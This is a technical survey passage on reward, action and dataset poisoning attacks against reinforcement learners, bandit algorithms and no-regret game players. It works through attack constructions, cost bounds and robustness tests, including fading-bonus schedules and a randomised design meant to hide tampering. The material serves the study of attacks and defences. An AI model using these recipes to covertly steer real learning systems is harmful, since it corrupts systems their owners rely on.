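*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also writes the attacker's task as an MDP, but for a victim whose policy is fixed. The attacker can intervene at four points in each step, altering the state, the victim's observation, its action or its reward. The attacker's reward can be the victim's loss, or 1 whenever the victim takes the target action. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values. An attacker who knows neither can learn the attack by interacting repeatedly with victims that follow the same policy. The paper also uses a related game to compute defences.

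Altering rewards can change a victim's behaviour only if its actions depend on past rewards, not just on its current observation. McMahan and colleagues cover this case by adding the victim's memory to the attacker's state. The computation then remains polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, written out as a list of responses to every possible history. That list grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With two states, two actions and two possible rewards, each remembered step has eight possible versions, so a ten-step memory has about a billion. A Q-learner's table can depend on everything that has happened since the start of training, so the polynomial bound is little use for attacking one. The paper's grid-world experiments alter states, perceived states and actions, but not rewards.

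### Can an attacker see the learner's estimates?

Huang and Zhu classify attackers by what they know. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities and all true costs, a peer sees only what the agent sees, an ignorant attacker sees only past costs, and a blind one sees nothing. An attacker must be omniscient to calculate the smallest fixed change, but doesn't need to know the agent's Q-values. The Fast Adaptive Attack requires the Q-values at every step, along with knowledge of the environment and the learning algorithm.

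An attacker can compute the learner's current Q-table without breaking into its memory. The Q-learning update is deterministic, so the attacker needs only the starting table, the learning rate, the discount factor, and a record of every state, action and altered reward. The operator of an untrusted simulator would have the records but might have to guess the settings. If the attacker in the two-state example assumed a learning rate of 0.9 when it was really 0.5, subtracting 1.22 from the reward would lower the estimate for staying only to 9.39. The agent would keep staying, but the attacker would conclude from its own copy of the table that the agent had switched.

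An ordinary user who fakes clicks has neither the records nor the settings. A deep Q-network is also harder to track from outside because it learns from randomly drawn stored experiences. An attacker would need to know both these draws and the initial weights, or read the network's current state directly.

Some later attacks use signals that are easier to observe than the agent's Q-values. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling wireless networks, the attacker tracks the agent's recent average reward and reverses the sign of the reward or scales it down when the average is high. The attacker still knows the environment and the algorithm. The average does not show which action the agent prefers in each state, so it is more useful for damaging the agent's performance than for steering the agent toward a particular policy.

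In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, an "adaptive" attacker reacts to the agent's past states, actions and rewards but can't see its internal estimates. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker can see the Q-table, though it must still see the true rewards. The attacker is a neural network of the same design as the victim and learns the attack by trial and error. It too tries only to reduce what the agent earns.

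## Testing whether a target policy can be forced cheaply

An online attack that penalises departures from the target policy and leaves the rewards of target actions alone can keep its cost low only if the penalties can give the target action a positive margin over every other action. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment intrinsically robust if no attacker can force a given target policy at sublinear cost, even on an ordinary learner without defences. An assessor can often check for this property in advance by calculating the largest margin the attacker could create.

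### Rewards that cannot go below zero

In the two-state example, staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and γ = 0.9. If every reported reward must lie between 0 and 1, penalties cannot create such a margin for "always move". They can at most reduce the reward for staying to 0, which ties it with moving, so the largest possible margin is 0. A learner then loses nothing by staying in half of all steps, and the attacker would have to remove the reward for staying 500,000 times in a million steps.

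This protection disappears if moving earns even a small reward. If moving earned 0.05, each stay would add 0.05 to the learner's regret after the attack. A learner with a regret of 1,000 could then stay at most 20,000 times in a million steps, and the total change would be at most 20,000.

The attacker can create such a gap by adding a small bonus to every move. Altering the rewards of target actions usually makes the total reward change grow in proportion to the number of steps T, but a tie is an exception because even a tiny bonus breaks it. A bonus of 0.03 adds up to about 30,000 over a million steps. It limits the same learner to about 33,000 stays, which add another 33,000 to the total. If regret grows like √T, the attacker can keep the total at order T^(3/4), which is sublinear, by making the bonus proportional to 1/T^(1/4). An attacker who doesn't know T can shrink the bonus over time.

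With the limit on rewards, an attacker can therefore still force "always move", but only by making a large total change to the rewards. Without the limit, the attacker could lower the reward for staying to −1 and change the rewards by at most 2,000 in total against this learner. A small bonus no longer helps when the largest margin is negative, because the attacker has to keep adding a fixed amount.

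### When changing rewards or actions alone is not enough

Rangi and colleagues construct an example with a negative margin. Each episode has two steps, and in each step the agent either stays in its state or crosses to the other one. The target policy is to always stay.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

An agent that starts in state 1 and follows the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it crosses first and then stays in state 2, the attacker can lower the reward for crossing to 0, but the agent still earns 0.6 in the second step because the attacker does not change the rewards of target actions. Crossing is therefore better by at least 0.1. The two-state example has a tie because its target actions earn nothing. Here, every action has a positive reward, and the attack fails because crossing leads to a better state.

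The result also depends on where episodes start. If they always start in state 1, an agent that follows the target policy never reaches state 2. The attacker can then make crossing worth nothing by reporting 0 for both actions in state 2. It will rarely have to do so, because the learner soon stops crossing. The proof by Rangi and colleagues excludes this attack because it assumes the attacker cannot change the reward of a target action, even in states the target policy never visits. If some episodes start in state 2, the attacker would have to lower the 0.6 in all of them, and the total would grow in proportion to T.

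An attacker who can only replace the learner's actions fails in the same example. If the attacker lets the agent cross, the agent can then stay and earn 1.6. If the attacker replaces crossing with staying, the agent earns 0.5, the same as it would earn by following the target. Replacing actions can only produce outcomes that are already possible in the environment, so it can't make departing from the target look worse than the worst of those outcomes. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes action-replacement attacks that work against any efficient learner, but only under an assumption that limits the choice of target policy. For other targets, the number of actions the attacker must replace may grow in proportion to T, or the attack may fail.

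An attacker who combines the two methods can force any target policy in this setting without knowing the rewards or transitions. Whenever the learner departs from the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner then can't improve its future rewards by departing, and it receives the lowest possible immediate reward. In the example, crossing from state 1 now earns 0 + 0.25, which is 0.25 less than following the target.

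The total manipulation in the combined attack is of order √T divided by the smallest mean reward of any target action, ignoring logarithms and the length of an episode. This total includes both the changes to rewards and the replaced actions. Rangi and colleagues assume that all mean rewards are above 0, which they describe as a way to avoid minor trouble with ties. The assumption matters more than that, because a target action with a mean reward of 0.01 makes the bound 25 times as large as one with a mean of 0.25. In the two-state example, where moving earns 0, the combined attack produces only a tie.

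No attack can succeed against every good learner if its total corruption, C, grows more slowly than √T. Rangi and colleagues show this with an existing robust algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C². Under such an attack, C² grows more slowly than T, so the algorithm's regret stays sublinear and the attack fails.

When rewards have no limits, the attacker can force any target with rewards alone, even without knowing the transitions. At step h of an episode with H steps, the attacker reports the following reward for a departure:

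lowest plausible reward of the target action − ε − (H − h) · (highest plausible reward − lowest plausible reward).

The last term covers the worst case, in which the agent earns the highest reward at every later step if it departs from the target policy and the lowest if it follows it. In the two-step example, an attacker who knew the rewards but not the transitions would report slightly less than −0.5 for crossing from state 1. An attacker who also knew the transitions could report slightly less than −0.1.

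### A test for environments with shared features

In a table, the attacker can lower the reward of one action without affecting the learner's estimates for the others. Large environments have too many states for a table, so many learners represent each state and action by a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), called features. In a linear MDP, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, with weights θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

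Shared features can protect a learner even when the attacker can report any reward. Suppose a news site describes its articles by how much sport and politics they contain, and the true weights are 0.8 for sport and 0.2 for politics. The click rate is then 0.8 for an all-sport article with features (1, 0), 0.2 for an all-politics article with features (0, 1), and 0.4 for a mixed article with features (0.4, 0.4). An attacker who wants the site to recommend the mixed article leaves that article's clicks alone. A linear learner infers from those clicks that the two weights add up to 1, so it must give at least one of the other articles a rate of 0.5 or more. The mixed article's largest possible margin over the better of the other two is therefore −0.1.

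If the mixed article had features (0.6, 0.6), its click rate would be 0.6. The attacker could then create a margin of 0.1 by reporting a rate of 0.5 for each of the other articles. This would require raising the politics article's rate from 0.2 to 0.5, because the weights must still add up to 1.

This protection depends on the learner as well as the environment. A learner that kept a separate average for each article would face an ordinary bandit problem, and the attacker could force it to choose the mixed article by deleting enough clicks on the sport article.

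*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) gave an exact test for one-step problems of this kind. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended it to linear MDPs with episodes of H steps. They look for altered weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints. The first two apply at every step h, in every state s that the target policy visits at that step:

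- Margin: Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every a other than π†(s)
- Unchanged target: φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h
- Size: ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d, at every step h

Here π†(s) is the target action, and the Q-values are computed from the altered rewards for an agent that follows the target policy afterwards. They are therefore linear in the weights, so the problem is a convex quadratic program that standard software can solve. By the theorem, an attacker can force the target at sublinear cost exactly when the largest margin, ε*, is positive. This test always gives an answer, unlike the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues, which leave a range of cases undecided.

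The size constraint does not keep rewards between 0 and 1. The two-step example has four state-action pairs, so the weights at each step can have a size of up to 2. The attacker could report −1 for crossing from state 1, which makes crossing worth −0.4, and the target would pass the test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite the example as a case their theorem covers, with a margin of −0.1, but that figure requires rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes that can start in either state. Anyone who applies the test should also limit rewards to the range the real system accepts, which only adds linear constraints.

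The table gives the largest margin in each of the examples when the attacker leaves the rewards alone along the target's path.

| Example | Range of reported rewards | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, "leave A, then stay in B" | 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Two states, "always move" | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Two steps, episodes always start in state 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Two steps, episodes start in either state | 0 to 1 | −0.1 |
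| Mixed article with features (0.6, 0.6) | Any | 0.1 |
| Mixed article with features (0.4, 0.4) | Any | −0.1 |

These negative margins are consistent with the proof by Ma and colleagues that an attacker who can set every reward to any value can force any policy in a tabular problem. If rewards in such a problem are unbounded, penalties alone are also enough. Intrinsic robustness requires a restriction on the penalties, such as a limited range of rewards or features that several actions share.

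Each result also applies to only one target policy, as the first two rows of the table show. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of similar policies, but only if all of them visit the same states. An owner worried about several different behaviours has to test each separately.

### Why the sign of the margin matters

If ε* is positive, the attacker can use the program's solution as an attack. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner takes the target action in a state on the target's path, and otherwise reports the reward that the altered weights give. The learner then faces a consistent environment in which the target policy is best, and its regret limits how often it departs from that policy, as with fixed penalties in a table. A positive margin can still be too small to help the attacker. If ε* is 0.001, a learner with a regret of 1,000 can depart in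 up to a million episodes, so the limit has no effect in a run of that length.

The converse is harder to prove, because it has to rule out every cheap attack, including attacks that change over time. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a learner that fits weights to past rewards by least squares and adds a bonus for actions whose features it has seldom seen. Suppose an attack with a sublinear total makes this learner follow the target in nearly every episode. The argument then has three steps:

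1. The learner takes each target action a number of times proportional to T, while the total change grows more slowly. The average change to those rewards tends to zero, so the learner's estimates for the target actions approach their true values.
2. Whenever the learner chooses the target action, its estimate plus bonus must be at least as high as that of every other action. The target's own bonus shrinks towards zero, so in the limit no other action has a higher estimated value.
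3. The learner's estimates therefore yield weights that satisfy all the constraints with a margin of at least 0, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

The proof shows that one learner with sublinear regret resists the attack, but others may not. On the news site, for example, the learner that ignores features remains easy to attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe LSVI-UCB as a standard, non-robust algorithm, but their proof needs a modified version that penalises large weights by an amount that grows with √T, rather than a constant one. They prove only that this version's regret is of order T^(3/4).

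The proof also doesn't cover a margin of exactly 0. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classify the environment as robust in this case, but they consider only attacks of the kind the program describes, which never change the target's rewards. If attackers may use other methods, "Always move" is a counterexample, since a small bonus forces it at sublinear cost.

### Tests on learned features

Few realistic environments are linear MDPs, so to test the theory on simulated control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. Training involves chance, so different runs produce different features for the same task, and only some runs gave a positive ε*. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust, then attacked a learner for up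 to 20,000 episodes.

The attacker tried to make Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, run backwards. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the goal was to make the car climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, it was to make the agent hold the pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright. The table shows how often the outcome matched the program's prediction.

| Task | Predicted attackable: total change levelled off | Predicted attackable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Predicted robust: total change did not level off | Predicted robust: learner did not adopt the target behaviour |
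|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions of success are more convincing than the predictions of failure, because a failed attack does not rule out that a different one would have worked. The tests in the table used only the white-box attack, which is built on the program's solution and so is unlikely to work when the program finds no positive margin. Even so, the learner showed the target behaviour in 7 to 12 percent of the cases the program had classed as robust.

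Both measures of success are also loose. To decide whether the total change levelled off, the researchers fitted a straight line to its growth over the first 500 steps and checked whether the later total stayed below that line. An attack would pass if its change per step fell by a tenth and then stayed constant, although the total would still grow in proportion to time. In MountainCar, the learner counted as having adopted the target behaviour if its average position was left of the start, whether or not it climbed the hill.

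Separate plots show how close the learner came to the target policy by comparing the weights of the two neural networks. This is a weak measure because networks with very different weights can behave identically. For example, reordering the units inside a network changes its list of weights but not its behaviour. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they are based on behaviour.

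The tests also show that the program's result applies to a particular set of features, not to the task in general. Half-Cheetah is attackable with some learned features and robust with others, so an owner can't conclude from one robust set of features that a robot is safe. The result is most relevant if the deployed learner uses the same features as the test.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested how errors in the inputs affect the result. They generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, and added random noise to the reward weights. When the original ε* was more than 0.1 away from zero, the program's classification stayed the same in at least 98 percent of cases at every noise level. Closer to zero, it stayed the same in 94 percent of cases at a noise level of 0.05, but in only 60 percent at 0.2. Noise in the transitions never changed the classification,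 but even a little noise in the features often did, which is a serious weakness for a test that relies on learned features.

### Attackers who must estimate the environment

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also bound the cost of their two-stage black-box attack, which first steers the learner and collects data, then penalises departures. All reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1. If the first stage lasts T₁ episodes, the total change is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

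H · T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · (√(T · T₁) + T / √T₁),

where S is the number of states. A longer first stage improves the estimates, which reduces the last term, but it also raises the other two. With T₁ = √T, the total grows like T^(3/4).

This result describes how the attacker's total change to the rewards grows with the number of episodes, not how large it would be in an actual attack. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, the factors in front of T^(3/4) multiply to 200,000. For a million episodes, the bound is then about 6 billion, although no attacker could change the rewards by more than 10 million in total. That maximum also grows with the number of episodes, and the bound falls below it only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

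The guarantee also depends on strong conditions. The learner must build a model of the environment and explore optimistically, and the attacker's estimates must pass checks after each stage. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the learner's regret stays low in the second stage despite the altered rewards it saw in the first.

If a check fails, the procedure returns "non-attackable". Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that this means only that their method is not guaranteed to work with the available data. The attacker might still succeed by choosing different states or by using changes that vary over time. An owner who tests their own system this way should therefore not treat the result as proof of safety.

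The cost of an attack can nevertheless depend on whether the attacker knows the environment in advance. In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of arms in each round, such as the road segments that make up a route. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) constructs an instance that an attacker with prior knowledge of the environment can manipulate at a cost that is sublinear in T and at most polynomial in the number of arms. An attacker without that knowledge cannot keep the cost this low. A white-box test can therefore show that an informed attacker would succeed in an environment where an outsider would not.

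## Steering the players of a repeated game

An outsider who wants a particular outcome from several agents learning together has to change what each agent prefers, even though each agent's results depend on what the others do. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows how to do this in a repeated game without states. The paper calls the outsider a designer because the method works equally well for a government that wants people to cooperate and for an attacker who wants them to lose.

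In each of T rounds, M players choose their actions at the same time. Each player then receives a loss, which is a negative reward. Players see only their own losses, not the other players' losses or actions. They don't know the game in advance, but each runs a no-regret learner.

The designer knows the game and chooses a target action for each player. Before each round, the designer sets a new table that lists the losses for every combination of actions, and the players receive these losses instead of the true ones. The cost of a round is the size of the change to the losses the players actually receive, so changing the losses for a combination nobody plays adds nothing to it.

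### Two rules for the new game

In Ma, Wu and Zhu's method, the designer keeps the original losses for the target profile, the combination in which everyone takes their target action. The designer changes the other losses so that each player's target action is strictly dominant, meaning it gives that player a lower loss than any other action whatever the other players do. This leads the players to the target profile in almost every round, and in those rounds they receive their original losses.

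Their basic method, the interior design, requires every player's loss in the target profile to lie inside the range of possible losses, at least some distance ρ from both ends. If d of the M players take their target actions, a player's new loss is

- target loss − (1 − d/M) · ρ, for a player who takes their target action
- target loss + (d/M) · ρ, for a player who takes any other action

When everyone takes their target action, d equals M and the loss stays the same. If k of the other players take their target actions, a player who abandons their own goes from target loss − (1 − (k + 1)/M) · ρ to target loss + (k/M) · ρ. The increase is (1 − 1/M) · ρ, whatever the other players do.

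The designer can also keep an original loss wherever it already favours the target action more than the formula does. This reduces the changes and can only widen the gap between the target action and the others.

### The prisoner's dilemma by hand

In the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is normally the dominant action, the designer wants both prisoners to stay silent. Losses range from 1 to 5 and the target loss is 2, so ρ can be at most 1. With ρ = 1 and two players, the formula gives a loss of 1.5 for a silent prisoner whose partner betrays and 2.5 for the betrayer.

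| Own action | Other prisoner's action | Original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Stays silent | 2 | 2 |
| Betray | Stays silent | 1 | 2.5 |
| Stay silent | Betrays | 5 | 1.5 |
| Betray | Betrays | 4 | 4 |

If the other prisoner stays silent, a prisoner now loses 2 by staying silent and 2.5 by betraying. If the other prisoner betrays, the losses are 1.5 for silence and 4 for betrayal. Silence is better by at least 0.5 in both cases, so it is strictly dominant. The formula would give a loss of 2 for mutual betrayal, but the designer keeps the original 4 because it discourages betrayal more.

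Both changes are necessary. Raising the betrayer's loss from 1 to 2.5 would by itself make mutual silence a Nash equilibrium. But mutual betrayal would remain one, because a prisoner who switched to silence alone would lose 5 instead of 4. Two learners who had settled on betrayal would have no reason to switch. Lowering the silent prisoner's loss from 5 to 1.5 removes the betrayal equilibrium.

Smaller changes to the losses would also work. If the silent prisoner's loss were 3.5 instead of 1.5, silence would still be better by 0.5. The total change in a round with one betrayal would fall from 5 to 3, although the prisoners might take longer to learn.

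### Why the players follow and the cost stays low

The proof has three steps:

1. Because the target action is best in every round of the new game, each departure adds at least (1 − 1/M) · ρ to a player's regret. A player with total regret R can therefore depart at most R / ((1 − 1/M) · ρ) times.
2. The players miss the target profile only in rounds when at least one of them departs. The number of such rounds is at most the sum of all the players' departures. If each player's regret is of order T^α, with α below 1, this sum is also of order T^α for a fixed number of players.
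3. The designer pays nothing in the remaining rounds and at most a fixed amount in each round with a departure, so the total cost is of order T^α too.

The players therefore choose the target profile in T − o(T) rounds, and the designer's cost is o(T). Regret does not account for how the other players might have reacted to a different choice, but this does not affect the proof, because a dominant action is best whatever they do.

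The bound on the total change to all players' losses grows with the square of the number of players, M, because more players can deviate from the target actions and each deviation can require the designer to change everyone's losses.

In their simulations, Ma, Wu and Zhu use EXP3.P, a bandit algorithm whose regret over T rounds is of order √T for any sequence of losses within a fixed range. Their explicit upper bound on the number of rounds without mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma is about 124√T. For 10,000 rounds the bound is 12,400, which is uninformative because it exceeds the total number of rounds. For ten million rounds it is about 390,000, or 3.9 percent of the total.

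### Results in three games

The other two games in the table have a benevolent designer. In the volunteer's dilemma, the designer wants all three players to volunteer, although each would gain by leaving it to the others. In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers share a pasture and can each graze up to 15 sheep. The price per sheep is √(30 − total sheep). In equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. If each grazed 10, both would earn about 31.6, so the designer's target is 10 each.

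| Game | Rounds with the target profile, for T = 10⁴, 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ | Average change to the losses per round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85%, 94%, 98%, 99% | 0.71, 0.28, 0.09, 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60%, 82%, 94%, 98% | 0.98, 0.44, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41%, 77%, 92%, 98% | 9.4, 4.2, 1.4, 0.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer changes the payoffs only in rounds when exactly one prisoner betrays, by a total of 5 each time. An average change of 0.71 per round over the first 10,000 rounds therefore means that about 14 percent of them had a single betrayal. These were nearly all the rounds that missed the target. The longest run has a thousand times as many rounds as the shortest, but the total change grows only from about 7,100 to about 300,000.

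The farmers start more slowly, probably because each has 16 actions to try instead of two. None of the targets is an equilibrium of the original game, so the designer is doing more than helping the players find an existing one.

These are averages over five runs with a single learning algorithm, and the losses contain no noise. The results confirm the theorem but give little evidence about players who learn in other ways. The designer must also be able to alter the losses of every player whose target action is not already dominant. An attacker with access to only one player could not use the method in any of these games.

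### When the target is already the worst outcome

The interior design fails if the target loss is at the edge of the range. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts as a loss of −1, a tie as 0 and a defeat as 1, the designer might want the first player to choose rock and the second to choose paper. The first player then loses 1 in every round. No other action can have a higher loss, so the designer can't make rock strictly better without lowering that player's loss at the target profile.

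The boundary design does this with an improvement that fades over time. Ma, Wu and Zhu mix two games. In the first, they replace the target losses with values well inside the range, such as 0, and apply the interior design to make the target actions dominant. In the second, every combination gives the players their original losses from the target profile, so no action is better than any other. In round t, the first game has weight

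w(t) = t^(α + ε − 1)

and the second has the rest. Here α is the exponent of the players' regret and ε is a number between 0 and 1 − α that the designer chooses. The target action is always strictly dominant, but by an amount that shrinks in proportion to w(t). With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the first player's loss for playing rock against paper is 0 in the first round, 0.75 in round 1,000 and 0.96 in round ten million. The advantage of rock over the other actions falls from 0.5 to about 0.13 and then to 0.02.

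The weight has to fade slowly enough that the players still respond to it. In the worst case, a player makes all their departures at the end, when each adds only about T^(α + ε − 1) to their regret. A player whose regret is of order T^α can then depart about T^α / T^(α + ε − 1) = T^(1 − ε) times. The improvements to the target profile add up to about T^(α + ε). A larger ε therefore means fewer departures but larger total improvements to the target. The two totals grow equally fast when ε = (1 − α)/2, which makes the total cost of order T^((1 + α)/2). For learners with regret of order √T, this gives ε = 1/4, a weight of t^(−1/4) and a total cost of order T^(3/4).

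This is much slower than the interior design. With ε = 0.3, the players chose rock and paper in 34, 60, 76 and 88 percent of rounds for the same four values of T, and the average cost per round fell from 1.7 to 0.40. In these simulations, the cost was lowest with ε between 0.3 and 0.4, while the theory predicts 0.25. Ma, Wu and Zhu attribute the difference to runs that were too short. In further runs of up to 100 million rounds, the lowest-cost value moved closer to 0.25.

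### Using only natural payoffs

A loss of 0.75 is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, so reporting one would reveal the designer's tampering. The discrete design reports only the lowest and highest natural losses, chosen at random with probabilities that give the right average. To produce an average of 0.75, the designer reports a loss to the player with probability 0.875 and a win otherwise. This restriction hardly weakened the attack. With ε = 0.3, the players chose the target profile in 35, 59, 75 and 88 percent of rounds in four runs of different lengths, and the average cost in the longest run was 0.41 instead of 0.40.

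Ma, Wu and Zhu present the discrete design as harder for players to detect, but players who know the rules could still notice it. They would never see a tie. Late in the run, the first player would also see a loss about 98 percent of the time, whichever action they chose, whereas random play in the real game loses only a third of the time against any opponent. If the two players compared their results, they would sometimes find that both had been shown a win.

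The randomisation can also increase the attack's cost if the designer applies it to a target loss inside the range. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer would have to report the target loss of 2 as 1 three times out of four and as 5 otherwise. This would change each prisoner's loss by an average of 1.5 per round, so the total cost would grow in proportion to T. The designer can avoid this by not randomising the target profile, whose original losses are already natural.

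### A fading bonus in the two-state example

A small bonus for every move can force the policy "always move" in the two-state example, even when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The boundary design gives a schedule for shrinking that bonus when the attacker doesn't know how long the run will last. Ma, Wu and Zhu do not study MDPs, so the calculation here extends their idea.

Suppose the attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the agent stays and a reward of t^(−1/4) when it moves at step t. The bonus for moving starts at 1 and falls to about 0.03 at step one million. If the agent moved at every step, the bonuses would add up to about

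(4/3) · T^(3/4) = (4/3) · 31,623 ≈ 42,000.

Both states offer the same altered rewards, so the agent's future rewards don't depend on which state it is in. Staying at step t therefore reduces the agent's total reward by exactly the bonus it misses. Each stay adds at least 0.03 to the agent's regret, so an agent with a regret of 1,000 can stay at most about 32,000 times. The attacker removes a reward of 1 each time, so its changes to the rewards total at most about 74,000 over the whole attack.

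A constant bonus of 0.03 would total slightly less, about 63,000. Over 100 million steps, however, it would add up to 3 million, compared with 1.3 million for the fading bonus.

The limit on departures relies on the agent keeping its regret low while the rewards change. EXP3, the algorithm on which EXP3.P is based, can do this because its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded losses. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that a fading change of this kind works against every bandit learner with such a guarantee. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the attack requires a total change to the losses of order T^(3/4). They also prove that any attack that works against all such learners requires a total change of at least order √T, and they leave open whether an attack can succeed with less than order T^(3/4).

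One of their tests matches the two-state example almost exactly. The target arm always has the worst possible loss and the other arm the best. Over a million rounds, EXP3 chose the target arm in 92.4 percent of rounds under attack and in 0.8 percent without it, and the attack cost about 114,000. The 76,000 rounds in which EXP3 chose the other arm account for two-thirds of this cost. The cost exceeds the 74,000 calculated above because EXP3's regret was higher than 1,000. EXP3 missed a bonus of at least 0.03 in each of those 76,000 rounds, which adds up to more than 2,000.

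Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a version of EXP3 built to withstand a given amount of corruption. When set to withstand a corruption of T^0.9, ExpRb chose the target arm in only 50.7 percent of rounds, barely more than the 50 percent expected from choosing between the two arms at random, and the attack cost rose to 515,000.

Many other guarantees assume that rewards stay the same on average. Jun and colleagues, for example, measure regret against arms with fixed means, and the usual guarantees for MDP learners such as UCRL2 assume fixed rewards too. They therefore don't limit how often an agent would stay while the bonus fades. That does not make these learners safe, because some of them would follow the bonus anyway:

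- UCB1, treating the example as a bandit with two arms, compares average rewards. After a million steps, the average for moving is still about 0.042, because it includes the large early bonuses, and the average for staying is 0. Working through UCB1's formula gives about 12,000 stays and a total cost of about 54,000.
- Q-learning with a high learning rate forgets the early bonuses. With γ = 0.9, it tries staying again whenever the bonus has fallen by about a tenth since the last attempt, because its old estimate for staying then looks too good. That happens only about 30 times in each state over a million steps, apart from random exploration.

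The fading bonus would be less reliable against a neural network whose estimates are off by more than 0.03, since late in the run the network might not detect the difference between moving and staying. As with other online attacks, constant exploration would make the cost grow in proportion to T. Learners designed for MDPs with arbitrarily changing rewards are more vulnerable, because the limit on departures applies to any of them whose regret against the best fixed policy grows more slowly than T.

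The effect of a fading bonus is harder to predict in larger problems, because outdated estimates could also mislead the agent about which states are worth reaching.

### Payments by a benevolent outsider

Economists and computer scientists had already asked how an outsider could improve a game's outcome. Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation* (2004) considers an interested party that cannot change the rules or fine anyone, but that the players trust to keep its promises. It promises payments for certain outcomes, and k is the most it will actually have to pay.

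Sometimes the interested party can get the outcome it wants without paying anything (k = 0). In one of their examples, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user who is alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user who is alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one and 2 on the slow one. The interested party wants them to choose different providers. It promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does best on the fast provider whatever the second does, and the second does best on the slow one whatever the first does. They therefore choose different providers, and the interested party pays nothing because neither promise's condition is met.

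Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible k for a given outcome is the sum of the most each player could gain by departing from it alone. This k is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner could reduce their loss by 1 by betraying a silent partner, so mutual silence costs 2 per round, or 2 million over a million rounds. The design of Ma, Wu and Zhu, which can raise the betrayer's loss instead of rewarding silence, cost about 90,000 in their simulation.

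In the later conference version, Ma, Wu and Zhu point out another difference. Players in k-implementation know the game and the promised payments, so they choose the action the designer wants at once. No-regret learners have to discover it by trial and error, so the designer pays for their early mistakes even when the target profile costs nothing.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. A mediator who can only make payments, as in k-implementation, tries to move no-regret learners from a bad equilibrium to a better one. The mediator pays a small amount for each target action and compensates players when other players deviate, which makes the target actions strictly dominant. Over T rounds, the average payment per round falls as T^(−1/4), so the total is of order T^(3/4), as in the boundary design.

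A fixed total budget is not enough to steer no-regret learners out of a bad equilibrium, however slowly the mediator spends it. Players who ignored the payments and stayed in that equilibrium would forgo at most the whole budget. In a long enough game, that loss is smaller than the regret a no-regret guarantee allows.

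## Poisoning recorded data from several agents

When several agents train on the same record of past play, an attacker can change what all of them learn by editing that record once. Wu and colleagues use a game with two players and two actions to show that running the single-agent dataset attack on each agent separately can waste effort. Each cell gives player 1's reward, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
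|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both players to take action 1. Each player already earns 1 more from action 1 than from action 2, whatever the other does, so the attacker doesn't have to change anything.

This may not be apparent from a player's own actions and rewards. Suppose the dataset has 10 records of each outcome in which the players chose the same action, and 90 of each outcome in which they chose different ones. Action 1 then earned each player a reward of 3 in 10 records and a reward of 1 in 90, an average of 1.2. Action 2 earned a reward of 2 in 90 records and 0 in 10, an average of 1.8. An attacker who treated each player as a single agent would try to close this gap of 0.6. With 100 records of each action, the attacker would have to change each player's rewards by a total of 60, or 120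 for both players.

The attacker's effort is wasted only if the learners take each other's actions into account. Wu and colleagues assume that each learner sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards. A learner that saw only its own actions would prefer action 2, and the attacker would need to change the rewards.

### Making the target dominant

Wu and colleagues' attack makes the target policy a Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium. In every state and at every step, each player's target action must have a higher Q-value than any other action, whatever the other players do at that step:

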